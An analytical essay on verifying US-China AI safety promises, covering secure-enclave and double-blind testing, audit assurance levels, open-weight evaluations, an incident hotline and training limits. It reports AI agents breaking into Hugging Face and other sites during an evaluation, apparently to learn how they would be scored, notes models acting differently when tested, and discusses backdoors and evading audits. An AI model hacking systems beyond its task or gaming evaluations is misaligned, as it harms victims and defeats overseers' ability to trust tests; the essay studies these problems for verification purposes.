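Anyone can compute the hash of an open-weight model and compare it with the hash of the tested file. Only the company has the file of a closed model, so a secure enclave would have to compute the hash and sign it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the model, the test code and the questions into an enclave, which would run the test and sign the result. The result would go into a public register, and users could check that they were using the audited model. The company would presumably have to run its public service in enclaves too.

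Even if the hash of a model's weights matches, developers may have changed its instructions, filters or tools. Any further training also produces a new hash, however harmless the change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want certificates to lapse when something important changes.

Companies have many models at once, including unreleased ones and versions with different guardrails for particular customers, such as government agencies. A company in Hangzhou could prove that its public chatbot had passed a biology safety test while a military laboratory used an untested version.

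### The double-blind pilot

Evaluators want to keep their questions secret because a developer who sees them can train a model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and because some questions about biological weapons are dangerous to publish. Developers want to keep their model weights secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot designed to protect both the questions and the weights.

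The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter commercial models. The questions came from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, held the keys to the questions and answers, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

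The enclave combined an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 in a Google data centre. Manufacturers of such processors burn secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturers also publish certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The enclave encrypts its memory with a temporary key.

A double-blind test works like this:

1. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers.
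2. The enclave hashes each layer of its software and signs the hashes. Each side checks them against the software it expects before sending any data.
3. The developer sends its model, and the evaluators send their questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It can hide sensitive parts of its own code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
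5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the British government's AI institute used GPT-2, a very old model, and only five rows of test data. As far as Trask and colleagues know, the new pilot was the first to protect both one organisation's valuable model and another's closed benchmark. The protection adds less than 5 percent to the computing required. Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

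However, the pilot didn't fully meet its own design. Gemini depended on some proprietary functions that were too hard to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or have the enclave check it all against the approved list. AVERI knew some code was uninspected and went ahead anyway. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running.

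A rival government would have far more reason to refuse. Google owned the model and the data centre, helped verify the enclave, and employs many of the people who wrote the paper. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. Chinese evaluators testing Gemini in the same set-up would rely on Google, Intel and Nvidia, which are all subject to American law. Americans would have the same problem with Huawei's enclaves, as they would in checks on chips. The small shared facility proposed for those checks might help here too.

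If the two governments trusted the hardware, a double-blind test would show that a particular file had received a particular score and that the company hadn't seen the questions. But the governments still wouldn't know whether the company uses the same file elsewhere, or whether a low score means that the model is safe.

The pilot's questions wouldn't be enough for that. AVERI's staff looked for answers that broke the benchmark's rules about hazardous content, which is closer to CAICT's content tests than to a measurement of uplift. But the same method could be used with a better test. The American government is also interested in the method. In March, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit whose software the pilot used (CAISI, 2026). The agreement covers tests in which the model, data or questions have to stay secret, for national security or other reasons.

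### What a low score means

Suppose the danger threshold is 20 percent, and the Hangzhou model answers 15 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 8 to 22 percent, so the model's true score may be above the threshold. With 400 questions and the same 15 percent score, the interval would be about 11.5 to 18.5 percent. A claim that gives the score but not the number of questions is therefore hard to use.

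A larger test doesn't help if the questions have little to do with the danger. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now do better than PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. Models would already have passed a threshold set at expert performance on such questions. But a person who wants to make a virus also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a written test can't show how far a model makes up for a lack of them.

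Public government tests don't answer this question either. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a Chinese open-weight model on a private set of sensitive biology questions. It recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. On that measure, a model that gave a detailed but useless recipe would look more dangerous than one that gave a short but correct hint.

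Testers can also get a low score by not trying very hard to bring out a model's best performance. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on the same mathematics questions without a prompt from Z.ai specifying how to lay out its answers. CAISI tends to report lower scores than other evaluators on the same questions from one well-known programming test, probably because they differ in the instructions and tools they give the model and in how much text they let it produce.

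Z.ai had good reason to publish the prompt that helped its model on a mathematics test, because it wanted a high score. A company whose model is being tested for biological-weapons capabilities wants a low score, so it has no reason to disclose prompts that would raise it. Outside evaluators would have to find those prompts themselves.

A test that allows only one attempt will understate what a model can do for a user who can recognise a success. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and an 88 percent chance in twenty. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

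An enclave can't prove that no other prompt would get the model above the threshold. The company could honestly claim only that testers with a certain amount of time, skill and access failed to find one. American officials would want to know who the testers were, which tools they used, and whether they had a version without safeguards. When CAISI measured the abilities of three closed American models for comparison with GLM-5.2, it used versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. The Hangzhou company would have to provide a similar version, and so give a rival's evaluators a more dangerous model than it gives its customers.

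### Models a rival can test without permission

Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so American evaluators can test them without a secure enclave or the developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't see CAISI's private questions or swap in a safer model. CAISI first checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's results on two published tests.

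CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber ability, GLM-5.2 was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to help on ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

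UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that the models had to attack from start to finish. One of these attacks required 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, as it had in CAISI's tests, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

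Britain's result is useful evidence that CAISI didn't distort the comparison, even though Britain is an American ally. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns against applying the results beyond cyber, so they are of little use for judging the risk from biological weapons.

Cheap models make repeated attempts easier. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at the long attack costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far on average.

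Open weights make it easy to check which model the testers have and how the test runs, but they also prevent the developer from guaranteeing that the safeguards will last. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, add filters, ban users or withdraw the model. Once weights are public, none of this works on other people's copies, and UK AISI says users can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, so it describes its findings on misuse as a lower bound.

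A biology score that depends on refusals is almost useless to officials assessing a model whose weights are about to become public. The Hangzhou company should also report a score for a version with the refusals removed. If that score is above the threshold, the main remaining safeguard is to withhold the weights.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave evaluators a short time to test the model before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American evaluation from that period. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models, and it did not refuse to help with offensive tasks. The evaluators could warn network defenders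 but had no authority over Moonshot's release.

Testing a published model also reveals nothing about the models that a company or an army keeps private. Evaluators may miss problems even when they can examine the inside of a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Officials in Beijing could say the same about American models, and a Chinese government database has listed an alleged backdoor in Claude.

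Chinese evaluators would find it harder to investigate American models, because the best ones are closed. They can query a public service, if they can get access, but can't study the weights or switch off the filters. The US therefore already has much better evidence about Chinese models than China has about American ones. An agreement on testing would have to give Chinese evaluators some new access to American companies, or China would gain little from it. If Chinese companies started keeping their best models closed, the US would lose most of its advantage.

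### How much assurance an audit gives

Checking a safety claim about a closed model requires giving outsiders access. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | Duration and access | What auditors could still miss | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions of a model and some internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
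| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's workings, test records and staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Tampered chips or monitoring equipment, and collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

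Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The Hangzhou company's announcement doesn't even reach AAL-1, because no outsider took part. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the audited model is the one customers get, but they would assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving them. An American official could learn a lot from such an audit if they doubted only the company's competence, but would need more if they suspected it of lying, perhaps on government orders. Brundage and colleagues say that even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high.

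They describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and think it may eventually be needed to verify American and Chinese cooperation on basic safety standards. They also say it appears infeasible today. Auditors would need:

- chips that can prove what they have run, and samples that inspectors can destroy to look for tampering
- tamper-evident records across the whole company, made with software that mathematicians have proved correct
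- full access for several audit teams that don't depend on each other
- short-notice inspections and rewards for staff who report hidden computing or theft

Some of these are research problems, and late 2027 looks optimistic. By one estimate, enough AI chips with the right security features won't be in use before 2032. Brundage and colleagues also made their dates conditional on significant investment starting soon.

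Access would be a problem even with perfect tools. AAL-4 auditors could inspect a company's training data, weights and deployment settings, so the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting cheating and protecting secrets would be most severe at this level. Brundage and colleagues suggest the audit teams might include people from several jurisdictions, some with security clearances. Neither government seems likely to clear the other's inspectors to examine its best model.

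### Test methods that rivals can share

Even without inspections, the two countries could develop some of the methods together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of research would be least dangerous to cooperate on. It considers four risks of joint work: making AI more capable everywhere, helping the rival in particular, exposing other national secrets, and giving the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

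Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods to be among the easier subjects for rival states to work on together, because a tool that confirms a claim doesn't have to reveal anything else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries could photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner could still hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and later use that flaw to fake compliance. To reduce this risk, they suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

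Shared protocols are also fairly safe, because they mostly record what both sides already know. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident or when a developer should test a model. The main risk is political, since governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own products.

Shared infrastructure is harder because a jointly run computing centre could train dangerous models as well as test them. But some testing software is already public, such as Inspect, a tool made by the British institute that CAISI used in its tests of GLM-5.2.

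The tests are the most sensitive part. A technique that brings out a model's full ability can also make the model better. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A good test for biological-weapons ability would also let anyone trying to build a model with that ability measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues would start with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content, and with research into what makes a test reliable.

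These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and several come from people who work to promote this kind of cooperation. But there is a precedent for drawing such a line. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

For the Hangzhou claim, the two countries could probably share the software that runs the test, the rules for reporting a score, and the number of attempts a model gets. They could practise on harmless biology, but would keep the dangerous questions and the best prompts secret.

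Because of that secrecy, American officials can't judge whether the questions measure the danger. With double-blind testing, each government could put its own secret questions to the other's model, so neither would have to accept the other's test. But a company whose model failed couldn't tell whether the questions were fair. The evaluators could commit to their questions in advance by publishing a hash of them, and show the questions to a few biologists acceptable to both sides if there was a dispute. The biologists would learn some dangerous things, so the group would have to be very small.

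### Who chooses the tests

By one count, in an article on the American law and policy site Just Security, CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. The same article calls for "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". A Chinese company that reads it has little reason to help CAISI test more thoroughly.

CAISI reports on commercial matters as well as safety, which will make it look to Beijing like part of an industrial policy. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek said that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and it treated censorship as a risk alongside security flaws. Cost and adoption matter to customers and competitors, but they don't show whether a model is dangerous.

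The mix of tests also affects the result. CAISI combines 15 sets of questions into a single ability score, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, for example from an even chance to a 91 percent chance. But a single score can't show that a model is strong in one subject and weak in another. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was weaker in cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning. Including more mathematics questions would therefore shrink the gap. CAISI's chart showed American models pulling further ahead of Chinese ones, while an independent index showed a fairly steady gap.

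The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, which is plausible for a government body. An evaluator can serve its government by choosing what to measure, even if it reports every score honestly. But the evidence doesn't suggest that CAISI cheats. It publishes its methods, and it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese models.

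Dong makes the same complaint about American testing in general. A system built around American companies' closed models looks, from Beijing, inseparable from those companies' interests. Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat. Brundage and colleagues similarly think that auditors, not the companies they audit, should be able to choose the measures, and that companies shouldn't be able to pick an auditor for being lenient.

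Between two governments, it is harder to say who counts as a third party. Singapore is one candidate, since its institute has already taken part in the double-blind pilot with its own questions. But even a neutral panel couldn't settle every question scientifically. Uplift studies might show that a model raises an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Whether that is above the danger threshold depends on how much risk a government will accept in return for the model's benefits, and the two governments may well disagree.

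## Which arrangements the existing agreement can carry

A state needs more verification of a promise when it would lose a lot, or the other side would gain a lot, from an undetected breach. If a government fails to report an AI accident over a hotline, the other government may be no worse off than it was without the hotline. But a government that stops training its best models while its rival secretly continues could lose its lead permanently. The table lists five possible arrangements roughly in order of how much verification they need.

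| Arrangement | What the experts' agreement supplies | What would need checking | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | A shared idea of which accidents are plausible | Whether the report is true and the cause was an accident | Agreed in September, without a public definition of an incident |
| Exchanging test methods | Most of the content | Very little, because each side can try the methods | Bessent expected it in November |
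| Human involvement in major military decisions | The principle | What happens inside command systems, which is nearly impossible to see | Described by Bessent, but not in any joint text |
| Testing each other's models before release | The kind of test, but no threshold | Which model the testers have, and how hard they tried | Not in the September texts |
| Limits on training or research | Concern about the danger, and some ways to check chips | All large-scale computing, hidden chips and researchers' work | Rejected by Trump |

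### The official talks of 2026

After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two governments would hold talks on AI. They held the first in September, as part of a trade negotiation. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative for eight hours in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. The same round covered tariffs and new trade and investment councils, so AI got only part of the time.

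The next day Bessent announced an emergency hotline and more talks in Shenzhen in November. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) says the two sides wanted to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that get out of control.

Each government published its own text after Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", with the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", with the next exchange "in November". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, super intelligence, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

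Trump seems to use "super intelligence" to mean all AI, but no accident so far has involved superintelligence as researchers use the term. The difference probably won't matter in a conversation, but it would matter in a rule about which incidents a state has to report. Both texts describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which doesn't oblige anyone to act afterwards.

Washington wanted little more than that. Before meeting Xi in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

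Bessent was a little more ambitious on 10 November: the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, published by Global Times (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. The account doesn't mention test methods or the incident channel.

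The officials' own round was to follow. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives 27 November as the confirmed date, with preparations under way inside the trade mechanism. Public reports up to early December don't establish whether the round took place or whether anyone had activated the incident channel. By then, in a separate dispute, three American agencies had warned companies that they could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they obeyed US sanctions or export controls, and Beijing had accused Washington of double standards. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) gives the next chance for progress as 14 and 15 December, when Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January.

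### Reporting an incident

An incident channel needs little verification, but officials have to know when to call. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify a call.

At the September talks the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Huxiu says the main unsettled point is who decides whether a threat is that serious, since China doesn't want the United States to set the definition alone. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would handle the alerts on each side. Bessent leads for the Americans, though a finance ministry isn't an obvious contact for a cyberattack. Huxiu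 says China hasn't made clear who would be responsible on its side. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so a Chinese official who suspects a military attack might have to choose between two channels.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes a good test. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, during an evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Suppose the dates were the same, but the victim was a Chinese company that hosts AI models, and the channel already existed.

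| Date | What Beijing could know | What Washington could know | What the channel could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Someone is breaking into a Chinese company | Nothing | A Chinese question: is this you? |
| 16 July | Roughly how the attackers got in | Whatever China passes on | Technical details for American companies to compare with their records |
| 20 July | The same | OpenAI's agents did it, if OpenAI tells the government | An American report of an accident |
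| Late August | Outside investigators' published findings | The same | Answers to questions about those findings |

For the first nine days, while China was deciding how to respond, the United States would have nothing to report. An American official who took a call on 13 July might honestly say that no American was attacking China. A week later, the same official would have to call back and explain that an American company's software had done it. Chinese officials would then know that the denial had been false, and they would trust the next message through the channel less. A safer answer on 13 July would be that the US government hadn't ordered an attack and was asking the AI companies to check.

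The channel would therefore be more useful for asking questions than for sending alerts. If American companies had to search their records within two days of a question from China, OpenAI might have found its agents several days earlier. A promise to notify Beijing also depends on the company's duty to notify Washington, since OpenAI's lawyers could easily have wanted another week before reporting.

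Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 50 percent chance that an American intrusion was deliberate. Nearly every government would call it an accident, say 95 percent of those that had an accident and 90 percent of those hiding an attack. An American statement that it was an accident would then lower the officials' estimate only to 49 percent.

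Suppose instead that the United States let Chinese investigators examine OpenAI's records, and that 60 percent of governments with a real accident would do this but only 5 percent of those hiding an attack would. The estimated probability of an attack would fall to about 8 percent, but only if the records helped show whether the break-in was deliberate. If OpenAI's logs matched the Chinese company's, that would show who broke in but not why, because a deliberate attack would leave logs too. The instructions the agents had received, their step-by-step reasoning and the design of the evaluation would be more useful evidence, but they are also the records OpenAI would least like a rival to read.

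Some evidence would be easier to provide. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked other websites too, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. Washington has no obvious reason to order an attack on an ally's data portal, so a pattern of victims like this supports the claim that the hacking was accidental. OpenAI could also hash its logs on 20 July and give Beijing the hashes, which would prove that nobody had edited the logs after that date.

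The experts' shared assessment helps most by lowering officials' starting estimate of the chance that an attack was deliberate. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the real attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them. A Chinese official who had never heard of such behaviour might think this a ridiculous excuse and start at 90 percent instead of 50. After the records were opened, that official would still see a 43 percent chance of a deliberate attack. Officials whose own scientists had signed the Shanghai statement, with its warning about systems that undermine their developers' control, would have more reason to believe the explanation.

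OpenAI could trace the attack because the agents ran on its systems. An attack by agents using a Chinese open-weight model on someone else's computers would be harder to trace, because the developer would have no logs to search. Beijing could then truthfully say that it did not know who was responsible.

Drills could test whether the channel works. If each side made twelve unannounced test calls in a year and the other answered all of them, this would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the other side answers at least 78 percent of such calls. But the drills would take place in quiet times, so they might not show whether either side would answer during a crisis, which is when the hotline call of 2023 was missed.

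### Exchanging test methods

The experts could carry out most of this arrangement. They have already agreed on many research priorities, and some test software is public. The receiving side doesn't need to trust the sender, because it can run the method on a model it knows well and check whether the results make sense. If a Chinese laboratory sends a poor test, the Americans lose only the afternoon they spend trying it.

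Bessent's "best practices" exchange could still consist of nothing more than a slide presentation from each side. A more demanding exchange would show how good each country's testers are. An American team could take ten copies of an open-weight model and secretly train five of them to do something harmless but unusual, such as solving an invented kind of puzzle, only when the question contains a particular phrase. The Chinese team would have to say which five. There are 252 ways to choose five models out of ten, so a team would be unlikely to identify all five by luck. Then the teams would swap roles.

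An exercise like this would give each side confidence in the other's competence without revealing any dangerous questions. It wouldn't show that the testers see the best models from Moonshot or Google, or that a failed test would stop a release. But shared methods would at least make the two countries' later safety claims easier to compare.

### Keeping humans in military decisions

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives two versions of the agreement from that interview. Under the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Under the second, "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. A general who orders an offensive and then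 lets drones pick their own targets would break the first version but not the second.

No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi asked for human control of AI in general, which is compatible with what Bessent said but is not the same promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major action and how much human participation is enough. The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is even vaguer.

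A case from spring 2026 suggests the missing details matter. Huxiu, retelling a CNN report based on four sources, describes an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a report saying the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces gathered to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, and the military called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment on CNN's story, and China's foreign ministry said it didn't know about the matter.

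If the story is accurate, humans were involved at every stage. An analyst asked the question, commanders gave the orders and soldiers were going to board the ship. The boarding would have complied with both of Bessent's versions but could have started a fight between two nuclear powers over a machine's mistake. The operation stopped because someone checked the evidence, which neither version requires.

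Huxiu suggests that the near miss led to the incident channel, because CNN published its story two days before the September talks. The timing is weak evidence, since Bessent had been planning AI talks since May. The channel might not have helped with the ship, because the Americans thought their information was correct. They had no AI incident to report until the danger had passed, and afterwards they had good reason to keep quiet.

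Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Experts can supply these scenarios, and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have already played through some.

Verification would be close to hopeless because inspectors would need access to the most secret software either military has, and operators could change that software after the visit. Even a record of human approvals wouldn't prove much, since inspectors couldn't tell from it whether the officer was thinking. An officer who approves 100 targets in an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each.

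The understanding can survive without inspections as long as each government has its own reasons to keep it. Few generals want a machine to start a war they didn't order. Those reasons are weaker for fast decisions, such as shooting down a missile, where the side that waits for a person may lose. Liao says China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents, and the American military would presumably like to do the same. A promise about the slow decisions at the start of a war is therefore much easier to rely on than one about the fast decisions during it.

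### Testing each other's models before release

When Bessent spoke of testing models before release, he apparently meant that each country would test its own. Letting each country test the other's models would be a much larger step, but both could benefit. Americans would get a chance to object to a Chinese open-weight model while its developer could still add protections or keep the weights private. Chinese evaluators could properly examine closed American models for the first time.

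Cyber ability is probably the best subject for mutual testing to begin with. If a model breaks into a test server, both sides can repeat the attack and see that it works. They don't need to agree on how much a laboratory protocol would help an amateur, as they would in a test of biological risk. Mutual testing is still better at disproving a safety claim than at proving one, because a failed attack may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt.

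One useful arrangement would let each country test one of the other's new models for ten days before release. If the testers found that the model could carry out an attack above a level the two countries had agreed in advance, they would show the developer's government how they did it. That government would then decide what to do. Neither country could veto the release of the other's model, which would make the arrangement easier to sign.

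American companies would worry that ten days of questions would let Chinese developers train on the answers. The double-blind pilot shows a way to release only the final results, though the two governments would still need hardware that both trust. The testers would worry that they had received a weakened version of the model. After release, they could repeat their successful attacks on the public version, and they would catch a substitution if that version did much better than the one they had tested. They couldn't do this for a model that the developer only uses internally or sells to an army.

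The experts haven't agreed on how bad a test result must be to delay a model's release. Without that threshold, a Chinese team could report that an American model had broken into 40 of 70 servers, and the American government could reply that this was normal for a 2026 model and no reason for a delay.

### Limits on training

MIRI, the group that campaigns for international limits, published a full draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require developers to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24, which inspectors would monitor. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence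 or make the agreement harder to verify.

These limits are so strict that nobody could legally train another frontier model, though people could keep using existing ones. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 20 times as much computing to train as the draft allows.

The 16-chip rule makes more sense after some arithmetic. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, a hidden cluster would reach 10^24 operations in:

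- about five years with 16 chips
- about ten months with 100 chips
- about one month with 1,000 chips

Satellites can reliably spot a site only if it has around 10,000 chips or more, so a site with 1,000 chips could break the limit every month without being seen. The agreement would therefore depend on tracing chips from the factory. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly one million chips to remain unaccounted for, and 1,000 chips is only 0.1% of that number.

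But a small breach of a strict limit may not be very dangerous. A model trained with slightly more than 10^24 operations would be much weaker than those already in use. To do a run of 10^26 operations, a cheat would need 100,000 chips for a month or 1,000 chips for about eight years. A low limit could therefore give inspectors time to act between the first violation and a serious one. This is the best argument for setting the limit so low, even though a low limit is harder to enforce exactly.

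Better algorithms would narrow the margin. If developers needed a third as much computing each year to get the same result, then after four years a training run of 10^24 operations would match one that takes about 8 × 10^25 now. A limit on training would therefore have to fall every year, or come with a limit on research.

### Limits on research

Restrictions on research are the hardest of these rules to verify, because ideas leave little trace. A cluster of 16 chips, which the draft wouldn't require anyone to declare, can do about 1.7 × 10^22 operations in a month, far too few to train a frontier model but enough for many small experiments with new training methods.

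The forbidden research would also be hard to define. A method that cuts a chatbot's electricity bill may also make a dangerous model cheaper to train. A study of how a model represents its goals could make it both safer and more capable. Inspectors would need to understand the work well enough to classify it, and by then they would have learned the idea. An inspector can't memorise a model's weights but can easily remember a change to an algorithm, so Coe and Vaynman's conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets would be worse here than in a data centre.

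That leaves mostly human sources, such as interviews, whistleblowers and records of who works where. A halt in publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the work had become secret. Inspectors could likewise ask what had happened to a well-known AI researcher who had stopped publishing. In 2026 this would be a weak signal, because companies already keep much of their research to themselves.

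Interviews are much more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. Suppose inspectors interview a random 5 percent of a country's AI researchers, and anyone on a secret project has a 10 percent chance of giving something away in an interview. Each member of the project then has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it. One round of interviews would expose a project with 50 members about 22 percent of the time, and one with 300 members about 78 percent of the time. In Gan's example, deterring a calculating rival took roughly a one-in-three chance of timely detection, so interviews might deter a large programme but not a small one. If AI systems do more of the research, projects will need fewer people, and interviews will work less well.

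### Whether China would accept limits while behind

The usual objection to such an agreement is that China won't accept limits while it is behind, and Kimmel's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this. A freeze in late 2026 would keep Chinese models about seven months behind American ones while it lasted. American companies would also still have many more chips than Chinese companies, so they could restart faster if the agreement collapsed.

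The objection is less decisive than it sounds, because China's choice depends on what it expects without a deal. Chinese leaders have reason to refuse a freeze if they expect to catch up, but if they expect the American advantage in chips to widen the gap, a freeze offers the best position they will get. American leaders likewise have more reason to accept a freeze if they expect their lead to shrink. If both governments are confident, both will therefore refuse, and in 2026 both sounded confident. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was building up its own chip industry, though he also thought that the Chinese were probably many years behind. Low demand for the H200 also suggests that an offer of more chips would do less to persuade China to accept limits than some Americans assume.

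The two governments could agree on limits even if each expected to win, as long as both thought the winner would probably lose control of what it built. The scientists say in their statements that this could happen, but neither government has acted as though it were likely.

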